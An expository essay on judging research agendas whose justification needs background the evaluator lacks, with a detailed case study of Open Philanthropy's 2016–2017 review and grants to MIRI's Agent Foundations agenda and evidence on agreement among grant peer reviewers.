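# Evaluating a research agenda when its justification needs background the evaluator lacks

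## What an evaluator without the background can and cannot check

A research agenda is a set of problems someone proposes to work on, together with a claim that solving them serves a stated goal better than the alternatives would. The claimant is the person, group or AI system that argues for the agenda. The evaluator is whoever has to decide on it, such as a funder, a reviewer, a policymaker, or someone overseeing an AI system that proposes its own research. Evaluators often lack the background needed to follow the argument, and many decisions have to be made before they could acquire it. Science funders have long had this problem. It is acute in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because some agendas there rest on long theoretical arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

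In a hypothetical case, a programme officer at a foundation has one day to decide whether to recommend a $500,000 grant. Over six years, the applicant has come to believe that nobody can make highly capable AI systems safe without first solving a handful of problems in mathematical logic. By evening the officer can establish that the applicant's papers exist, that the budget adds up, that the applicant quotes other people's results correctly and that the twelve-page application contains no plain contradiction. It is much harder to establish whether the logic problems matter, because the applicant's confidence that they do comes from years of reading, failed attempts and conversation, most of which is not in the application.

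### Facts, concepts and trained judgement

Facts are the easiest part of the missing background to write down. If the applicant writes that only four people work on these problems, the officer can look those people up. Such claims are legible to her, meaning she can understand them with the background she already has.

Concepts are harder to convey in writing. The applicant can define a term from logic in two lines, and the officer can repeat the definition an hour later but still be unable to tell correct uses of the term from wrong ones. Textbooks teach concepts through exercises and worked examples, in a fixed order, over months. An applicant with twelve pages can name the concepts but doesn't have room to teach them.

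The hardest part of the background to write down is trained judgement about which problems are promising. Researchers call this taste. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, describes it as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and as something people find hard to work on explicitly. Researchers use it in many small judgements, such as which odd result to chase, which experiment will be inconclusive, and when to give up. They acquire it by making such choices and seeing how they turn out, which can take months or years when the choice is of a problem. The applicant can state the conclusions of this judgement ("this problem is more tractable than that one") but cannot hand over the experience behind them. That is a serious gap for a research agenda, because an agenda is itself a choice of problems.

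### Inferential distance

The gap between the two parties is usually called inferential distance. The entry *Inferential Distance* on the web forum LessWrong defines it as the number of steps or concepts one person has to share with another before they can get their point across. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose agenda the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016 and 2017.

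Yudkowsky argues that people systematically underestimate the distance, and offers an evolutionary reason. In a band of at most 200 hunter-gatherers without writing, everyone shared the same general knowledge, so explanations needed one new concept at most. Someone who found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but never what an oasis is or why water is worth having. Someone who made a claim with no obvious support was therefore probably a liar or a fool, and someone who failed to see an obvious point was slow or obstinate.

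Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge each other when neither notices that the listener lacks a step in the argument. His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist would find that argument powerful, because physicists learn a history in which simpler theories kept winning. A listener who doesn't know that history finds the remark only mildly interesting, sees the biologist treat it as decisive, and concludes that the biologist is infatuated with the idea, while the biologist concludes that the listener is an idiot. Yudkowsky recommends starting from what the audience already accepts and supporting each statement with earlier ones. He warns that an explainer who mentions the gap in background aloud will merely sound condescending.

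The evolutionary story is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky reports no measurements. People underestimate how long most tasks take, including explaining, and that would account for the effect equally well. The effect matters more to the programme officer than its cause, and it can be large. Suppose the applicant's case rests on twelve unfamiliar ideas, each building on the last, and the officer has a 90% chance of grasping each one if she has grasped those before it. She then has about a 28% chance of following the whole argument to its conclusion.

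None of this is evidence for or against the conclusion. A long chain of reasoning also gives the claimant more places to go wrong, and the officer cannot easily tell a missing premise from one she has not learned yet.

### Believing for reasons one does not have

If the officer cannot follow the argument, she may still be able to believe it on someone's authority. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) considers a person A who has evidence for a proposition and a person B who does not, but who has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig holds that this makes B's belief in the proposition rational, even if B could never have carried out the inquiry, cannot assess A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would have to be called irrational.

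B's reasons support the claim that A knows the subject, but they add nothing to the case for the proposition itself. A chain of appeals to other people's knowledge has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require.

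Hardwig admits that a layperson can do little to test an expert. Good questions will expose only a few of the more obvious quacks. She can raise an objection, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is any good. She can ask other experts, but then she depends on them too. She can also look for bias, bad faith or pressure from colleagues. Hardwig thinks such grounds count for more with laypeople than among peers, who can test the argument directly. He grants that when the best experts disagree, she has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or decide on some basis that is not rational.

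Hardwig's account is harder to apply to research agendas because of a condition he states himself. He defines an expert as someone who has inquired into a question in a sustained and systematic way, and he thinks deference makes sense where such inquiry helps to settle the question. Six years of study have surely made the applicant an expert on the problems in logic, but it is far less clear that six years of study make anyone reliable about which problems will matter for the safety of future AI systems. The few people who have studied that question may also be the ones asking for the money. An officer who defers to a cardiologist can rely on a profession with many members and many past patients, but she has nothing comparable when she evaluates a research agenda.

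### What a computer can check

In mathematics, an evaluator who lacks the background can now check at least the proof itself without deferring to experts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. There was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

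Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. In Lean, a small trusted program called the kernel does this. Any program may contain a bug, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends also running several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share the same bug.

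Within a day, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the result. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

Hardly anyone understood the argument at that point. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked it as the least "digested" of three results announced that day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein then began a guide for human readers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) says the second draft has 265 pages and reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. Someone who only needs to know whether the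 Riemann hypothesis is true doesn't need to understand the argument or read the guide.

The software establishes that the code proves a formal statement, but one step still needs a person with background, who has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two lines of Lean look like Fermat's Last Theorem but state something false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zeros satisfy the equation.

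This step was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. It can be much harder. To read one recent formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a person has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the important ones. Readers of ordinary papers that come with Lean code face a related problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that an AI can translate a written argument into code that passes Lean's check but no longer matches the argument.

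So with a proof checker, an evaluator needs expertise only to understand the theorem's statement, not to follow the whole proof. This doesn't make a research agenda easier to evaluate, because the hard part is judging whether its results would serve its goal. Even if software verified every theorem the applicant in logic proved, the officer would still not know whether those theorems make AI systems safer.

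She has to judge whether $500,000 would do more good here than elsewhere, and to do that fully she would need background in the rival uses of the money too. The answer also depends on forecasts, such as how engineers will build AI systems in ten years and whether somebody else would solve the same problems anyway. Years may pass before anyone can tell whether a solved problem helped, and if she turns the grant down, nobody will see what the work would have produced.

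### Two errors and what a verdict is worth

The officer can reject a good agenda because she did not understand it, or accept a bad one because she blames herself for being unconvinced. Both mistakes start with her reading the case and finding it unpersuasive. The applicant can tell her that the case needs more background than she could learn in a day, and that may well be true, but a crank can sincerely tell her the same thing.

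Foundations probably learn more from bad grants than from bad refusals, because a grant leaves reports and accounts behind. That may make them warier of bad grants than of bad refusals. But if they become stricter, they will refuse more good proposals, and if they become more lenient, they will fund more bad ones. To reduce both errors, they need more informative verdicts.

A verdict is diagnostic if it is much more likely when the agenda is good than when it is bad, or the reverse. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads:

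odds that the agenda is good, after the verdict = odds before the verdict × (probability of the verdict if the agenda is good ÷ probability of the verdict if it is bad)

Suppose the officer thinks an agenda has a 50% chance of being good and sends the application to a reviewer. This reviewer would be unimpressed by 95% of bad agendas and 85% of good ones, because understanding the good ones takes background the reviewer lacks. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the officer starts with odds of 1. An unimpressed review multiplies those odds by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, which gives about 0.89. The officer learns almost nothing from the review, since the probability that the agenda is good only falls from 50% to about 47%.

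If a reviewer would be unimpressed by only 40% of good agendas, the same verdict gives odds of about 0.42 that the agenda is good, or a probability of about 30%. The table also shows the results if each reviewer were impressed instead.

| Good agendas that leave the reviewer unimpressed | Bad agendas that do | Probability of a good agenda after an unimpressed review | After an impressed review |
|---|---|---|---|
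| 85% | 95% | 47% | 75% |
| 40% | 95% | 30% | 92% |

Praise from the reviewer in the top row is therefore useful but rare. At even prior odds, that reviewer would be unimpressed nine times in ten.

Each additional review of the same kind adds little evidence. If reviewers erred independently, it would take about eight unimpressed ones from the top row to lower the probability as much as one from the bottom row does. But reviewers who all lack the same background will tend to miss the same good agendas, so eight of them may lower it little more than one would.

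If the officer completely accepts the excuse about inferential distance, she treats the unimpressed verdict as equally likely for good and bad agendas. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the verdict doesn't change her estimate that the agenda is good. If only one application in ten is good, that estimate stays at 10%, compared with about 9% if she takes the top row's reviewer at face value. The failure to persuade would count in the agenda's favour only if good agendas failed to impress reviewers more often than bad ones do, and a claimant who suggests this should give the officer some evidence.

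An evaluator has to estimate these percentages for her own reviewers. Choosing reviewers with more background should reduce the share of good agendas that they miss. It can also reduce the share of bad agendas that leave them unimpressed, if they acquired their background in the claimant's own circle and share the claimant's assumptions. Suppose 20% of good agendas and 25% of bad ones would leave such reviewers unimpressed. Although they would follow every step of the argument, their endorsement would raise the officer's estimate of the chance that the agenda is good only from 50% to about 52%.

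## Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI's research agenda, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much to give MIRI. Its staff already believed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, and they had been talking to MIRI for years. They still could not tell whether its research was any good, so they set up a long review and published much of the record. The record includes MIRI's predictions, made before the reviews came in, of what the reviewers would think.

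### The agenda and the people who could judge it

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it turned to technical research, on a programme it called Agent Foundations. In *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, it argued that theoretical work done now would later make it easier to build aligned AI systems, which pursue what people actually want. Most of the problems MIRI thought were ready to work on concerned "highly reliable" agents, which would reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers had not foreseen.

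One of these problems was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic to give a probability of 1 to every claim the axioms prove and 0 to every claim they refute. The claim that the trillionth digit of π is 5 must therefore have a probability of 1 or 0. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly say 10%, and MIRI wanted a theory that allowed this. Another problem was reflection, or how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. This is hard because Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

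In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that logic was just the best tool mathematicians had for representing claims such as "this program outputs 7". He did not expect anyone to build practical AI out of it. He thought any generally intelligent machine would have to reason about things it lacked the resources to compute, and he doubted that people could make such reasoning safe without understanding the principles behind it.

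Anyone judging the agenda had to follow the mathematics and have a considered view of how AI might go wrong. Open Philanthropy found few people who clearly had the right context. MIRI was outside mainstream academia, and much of its work did not belong to any academic subfield.

### Who reviewed what

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work on which Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have collaborated. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned reflection.

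The technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names it withheld. By its account, three of the papers had two outside reviewers each. The paper on reflection had only one, because hardly anyone had the right background for it.

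No outsider reviewed the fifth result, a method called logical induction. MIRI had not written it up yet and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, saw a presentation of it.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, above all why it should matter for safety, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. After all the reviews were finished, he, Beckstead and the executive director, Holden Karnofsky, spent a day discussing them with the advisers.

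Beckstead asked the two groups of reviewers different questions. He asked the outside academics whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved the understanding of topics such as reasoning with limited powers of deduction. The academics did not have to say whether the results would make AI safer. He asked the advisers to judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and then how much getting more results of this kind would help reduce the risks from AI.

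This was a sensible way to use people's expertise. It also left the main question, whether the agenda served its goal, to four advisers and Dewey, all of whom worked for the funder or advised it. The following year, a commenter on an online forum pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning, in which researchers train AI systems on data, or favoured safety work based on it. If they shared a blind spot, a day of discussion among themselves would probably not have exposed it. The commenter named some other people who knew MIRI's work well, but three of them had since joined MIRI.

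### What Soares predicted and what came back

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares how likely each group was to answer "good", "meh" or "bad", and which answers Open Philanthropy should treat as informative. He also invited Soares to tell him if the whole exercise was a waste of time. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers, with the caveat that he had not thought about them very hard:

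| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer liked the general area but not the particular problems; the other was not very impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One reviewer found problems in the main proof; the other thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge |
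| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | The reviewer found it technically impressive |

The first three papers each had two outside reviews and the last had one, so his figures imply slightly more than one "good" among the seven. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, both internal and external reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the last paper a notable exception. Overall, the outside reviews were about as favourable as he had predicted.

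Soares did underestimate the last paper, which implements a form of reflection in HOL, a logical system used in theorem-proving software. He remembered the paper as leaving out the connection to AI and expected most reviewers not to understand it. But the one outside reviewer suggested that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. The reviewer also noted that MIRI had not yet tried the method on any realistic case, and called the project high-risk and high-reward.

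Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found a result incorrect. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found several problems in the proof of a central lemma. The reviewer concluded that the main theorem could not be considered established, though the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

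Soares was less worried by the cool reception of the first two papers, which he had told Beckstead he counted as one result. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to assign probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims. For instance, if two claims exclude each other, their probabilities add up to at most 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gives a way to learn from patterns, so that someone who has seen many digits of π will consider a distant digit as likely to be 3 as 5. Soares did not find either method very interesting in itself. He was interested because the simplest ways of doing the two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to reconcile them had led to logical induction. A reviewer who judged one of the papers on its own could easily have missed this.

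### What an unimpressed review was worth

MIRI had also predicted, more generally, that reviewers were relatively unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed review was very weak evidence of whether MIRI had made such progress.

Soares's figures give a rough idea of how little Open Philanthropy would have learned from a review less favourable than "good". On average, he gave the four papers about a 16% chance of a "good". He believed the work was real progress, so suppose that 84% of reviews of a good agenda would be less favourable than "good", and 95% of reviews of a bad one. By the odds formula, one such review would take a funder who began 50% confident that the agenda was good to about 47%, and a "good" would take the same funder to 76%.

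If MIRI was right about its reviewers, Open Philanthropy should have given little weight to a lukewarm review and a lot to an enthusiastic one. If MIRI had claimed that its progress had no effect on reviewers' opinions, praise would have been uninformative too.

Soares made the prediction before the reviews arrived, so MIRI could not have invented it afterwards as an excuse. But he had seen how earlier peer reviewers reacted and expected similar reactions. Someone in his position whose research was weak could have made an equally accurate prediction.

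Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave a different reason for distrusting the reviewers' impressions. In an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the review, he argued that progress in AI safety mostly looks like greater conceptual clarity. His example was an AI system's off switch. Most people, he said, get no further than joking that holding the switch might be dangerous. An early proposal called utility indifference, which would make a system indifferent to whether anyone switches it off, had failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as a lot of progress because it showed researchers a definite problem to solve.

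He expected the techniques that eventually work to have simple cores, each about three paragraphs long. He also expected that any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Where MIRI's current solution looked hard, he wrote, its researchers were still flailing around.

Good ideas often look obvious afterwards, but so do trivial ones. A funder could try to tell them apart by giving capable researchers the problem without the solution and seeing what they came up with. Beckstead's question about how hard the results were to get relies instead on the reviewer's guess after reading the solution. The HOL paper was the one that most impressed an outsider, but if Yudkowsky was right, its technical difficulty was also weak evidence of its value.

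The reviewers' reasons were often more informative than their overall impressions. A missing step in a proof, for example, is a defect whether or not the reader cares about AI safety. Soares and the reviewers largely agreed on the technical merits of two of the papers. He called the harshest review of *Asymptotic Convergence* quite good and agreed with most of it, and he accepted that the lack of natural examples weakened *Inductive Coherence*.

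### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research the organization might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. The advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

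They generally did not think it crucial to solve MIRI's research problems, though some thought a solution would help if one could be found. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world, arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

Christiano had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. If the agenda was good but hard to follow, people who had thought about it longer would tend to be more optimistic. But people also tend to spend longer on approaches they find promising, and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, so his optimism is weak evidence.

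The funder had considered a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, with which MIRI could have hired four to six more researchers. It decided on $500,000, for an organisation that was then spending about $2 million a year. Its staff gave several reasons for paying anything at all:

- They were unsure of their own assessment. MIRI had worked on these problems for years when few others did, and if its research was better than it looked, support could be very valuable, especially as traditional funders were unlikely to provide it.
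- A grant would probably increase the number and variety of people working on AI safety. MIRI was unusually pessimistic, and the funder wanted some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches might fail.
- The research might improve, since MIRI had just started a second agenda closer to machine learning.
- MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, and had helped other useful people and projects to get started.
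- Its senior staff had given the review a great deal of time, for which the funder thought some payment was due.

One could accept most of these reasons without accepting the argument for Agent Foundations. The reasons also left the size of the grant almost completely open. The staff thought they could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose the one they felt best signalled their attitude.

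Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant after a year and to reassess MIRI more thoroughly after two. By then it would probably want a stronger, easier-to-evaluate case for the agenda, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit. A research group can meet the first condition partly by explaining its work better, even if the research has not improved.

### The second grant

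In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the annual rate of the first grant and not far below the figure Open Philanthropy had turned down.

The main reason for the large grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding, as did at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, and was less worried that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

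On balance, Open Philanthropy's advisers still left it sceptical. But it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. That claim could be true even if the research also had a good chance of being worthless.

If MIRI was right that reviewers were rarely impressed by its work, it makes sense that one enthusiastic expert counted for more than several lukewarm ones. The reviewer had also looked at the result MIRI considered its best, which no outsider had assessed in 2016. But the weight of the review depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. On the figures above, one enthusiast among ten independent reviewers would raise a 50% estimate only to about 51%. Open Philanthropy had consulted twelve people in 2016 alone, although they read different papers and were hardly independent. It did not publish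 how many experts it had approached about logical induction.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the expert's review. It had explained the first grant at length and released many of the reviews behind it, but explained a later grant, more than seven times as large, in a few paragraphs. A philosopher of science objected publicly, pointing out that logical induction had not appeared in any peer-reviewed journal. She argued that a panel should have judged the project because a single reviewer may be biased or have blind spots. When she asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria, it replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning but did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

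Anonymity is normal in peer review and helps reviewers to be frank, but here it left other donors unable to check the reviewer's judgment. In Hardwig's terms, they had to believe that Open Philanthropy had good reasons to believe that the reviewer had good reasons, without knowing who the reviewer was or what the reviewer thought the result showed.

### Distance or weak research

Soares thought that much of the disagreement came from inferential distance and blamed himself for part of it. In an online forum in late 2016, he wrote that he had expected a large gap with most of the advisers because MIRI had hardly discussed its reasoning with them. The gap with Dewey surprised him because Dewey had worked with MIRI before and knew the field well.

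Midway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had understood so far. Soares found many places where he thought he had conveyed one idea and Dewey had come away with another. Soares later decided that he should have asked Dewey to explain MIRI's views back to him much more often.

Soares also regretted trying to answer directly when Dewey asked, for example, which specific failure an advanced AI system would exhibit if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. He thought he should have said at once that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Its researchers imagined trying to design a safe system with unlimited computing power, and then worked on whatever they could not do even in theory. They chose among these problems by mathematical intuition, which Soares found very hard to pass on. He hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would eventually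 make its intuitions easier to judge.

His critic in the exchange was Gregory Lewis, posting as Thrasymachus. Lewis thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or not doing much good research. He found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since two of the people involved had worked with MIRI, one had spent over 100 hours on its agenda, and the funder had also brought in outside experts. Lewis wrote that attributing the adverse review to a lack of understanding made MIRI seem more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He thought its prospects of collaborating with the wider AI community looked grim if it could not convince someone like Dewey. He wanted to see papers, recognition from other researchers and interest from industry. He was also baffled that MIRI had submitted papers it considered technically unimpressive.

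Soares called the choice of papers an honest miscommunication. MIRI had listed its most important results, and Open Philanthropy then used those papers in a kind of review they were not suited to. MIRI had also offered a paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of being rated "good" by outsiders, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

Both explanations can be partly true. Dewey's write-up is good evidence for distance, because it identified specific misunderstandings that weak research alone would not have produced. But those misunderstandings were about why MIRI worked on its problems, so they do not explain why specialists thought *Asymptotic Convergence* added little to what they knew. Soares agreed with the specialists on that point and said MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week. Lewis has the stronger argument about how much technical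 progress is visible in those papers.

Distance better explains the doubts about relevance, though probably not completely. Dewey kept discussing the agenda with MIRI, published his own reconstruction of the case for it in 2017, and still thought it unlikely to help much. In his replies to the reviewers, Soares traced most of the difference in priorities to two disagreements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic about using basic research to influence which kind of advanced AI people would build first. Disagreements about forecasts like these can persist even when both sides fully understand each other.

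Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, and lost. According to *Bet Payoff 1 OpenPhil MIRI Grant Increase*, he lost a similar bet to another person when the funder announced the larger grant. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. But the bet only partly tested his view, because it depended on the funder's opinion. He would have lost even if the anonymous reviewer had been wrong about logical induction.

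### What became of the agenda

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a new project, most of which it kept private, to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on current machine learning. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) includes Soares's assessment that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was assessing the new project, though people sometimes take his comment as MIRI's verdict on Agent Foundations. MIRI was still pursuing Agent Foundations, and the same update listed two pieces of theoretical work among MIRI's most interesting public research of the year.

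MIRI dropped the agenda in 2024. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time, because AI was advancing so fast. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of a change of strategy. In December, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research as a whole had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and said it would now concentrate on informing policymakers and the public.

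Not everyone at MIRI regards the agenda as a failure. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Duncan Sabien, an employee giving his own opinion, called the Agent Foundations team a "slam dunk at the time". He credited it with a lot of good research and with ideas now foundational to AI researchers' discussions of agency. He was answering questions about why anyone should donate to MIRI, and he gave no examples.

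Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the thorough reassessment that it planned in 2016. Longterm Wiki's *Open Philanthropy*, an entry in an online reference work, lists another general support grant to MIRI in 2019, but that grant doesn't show what Open Philanthropy thought of Agent Foundations in particular.

None of this shows who was right in 2016. MIRI abandoned the agenda because it expected the results to come too late. That could happen to a sound agenda if AI advanced faster than expected, or to one that was never going to produce anything useful. MIRI has also become pessimistic about other people's alignment research, so its decision to abandon the agenda does not suggest that the alternatives the advisers preferred were any better.

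The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up well. The most capable AI systems now come from deep learning, and MIRI's basic research has not led developers to build a different kind. The evidence so far therefore favours the advisers on the second of Soares's cruxes. The first is still open, because researchers still disagree about how hard it is to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. If it proves as hard as Soares feared, MIRI will have been right that such an understanding was needed, even if Agent Foundations was a poor way to get it.

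## Review of grant proposals by expert panels

Open Philanthropy had to devise its own procedure for reviewing MIRI. Most public science funders have an established one, and they use it often enough that researchers can measure how well it works. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), for instance, spent more than 80% of an annual budget of $30.3 billion on peer-reviewed grants, according to Pier (2017).

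### From proposal to decision

The applicant writes a proposal within a page limit. The funder's staff then look for reviewers who know the subject, but often have to settle for whoever is willing. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that academics turn down nine out of ten requests to review from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's research funder.

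Each reviewer reads the proposal alone, writes comments and gives a score, which at UKRI runs from 1 to 6. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026), UKRI then drops the proposals with low average scores and sends the rest to a panel. Each panel member covers several proposals and sees the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own preliminary scores. The panel then meets and ranks the proposals without knowing how many will be funded.

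At the NIH, two or three panel members serve as the main reviewers of each application, reading it closely and scoring it. The panel usually drops the weaker half of the applications without discussion. The main reviewers present each remaining application, and then every member scores it, including the many who have not studied it.

Some of the background needed to judge a proposal is lost at every step of review. The applicant leaves most of it out of the proposal. A reviewer may know enough to fill the gaps, but she cannot put all that knowledge into her comments. The rest of the panel mostly has to take her word, so they are in the position of Hardwig's layperson even though they are scientists. They also have little time. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* describes American biomedical panels that judged an average of 25 applications in two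 days. If they worked eight hours a day, they had less than forty minutes for each application.

Two reviewers may also give a proposal the same score, say 3 out of 6, for different reasons: one because a key step in the argument is wrong, and the other because she could not follow that step. The panel needs to know the difference, but the score doesn't show it. Their comments might, but only if the second reviewer realises that her own understanding may be the problem.

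Reviewers' comments may contain little about the argument. Müller, Okasa and colleagues (2025), in *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review*, used machine learning to classify the sentences in 39,280 reports to the Swiss National Science Foundation. On average, 20.4% of a report dealt with the applicant's track record and only 8.5% with whether the methods were suitable. Reports on mathematics were the shortest, at 573 words, and had the largest share about the track record, at 25.6%. A panel judging an agenda in mathematical logic might therefore receive about a page from each reviewer, with a quarter of it about the applicant.

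### How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers' scores for the same proposals tend to agree only weakly, which suggests that merit is hard to see in a proposal. Sandström and Thelwall put the typical correlation between their scores at 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two reviewers' scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that one reviewer's scores were no guide to the other's.

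In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the funder. Correcting each score for how harshly its reviewer generally scored reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, which is harder for a funder to correct.

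In the best-known experiment on the subject, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* reports that reviewers did not agree about the applications' quality in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research in it. Individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but a member of the team says in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that different reviewers did not convert the number of weaknesses into a score in a consistent way.

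The applications in this experiment were unusually alike in quality. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that the NIH had funded all of them, some straight away and others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to tell excellent applications from good ones, and their failure to do so doesn't show that they would have missed a bad one. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, only half of which the agency had funded. Agreement was still low, so the narrow range of quality probably doesn't fully explain the reviewers' disagreement in the first experiment.

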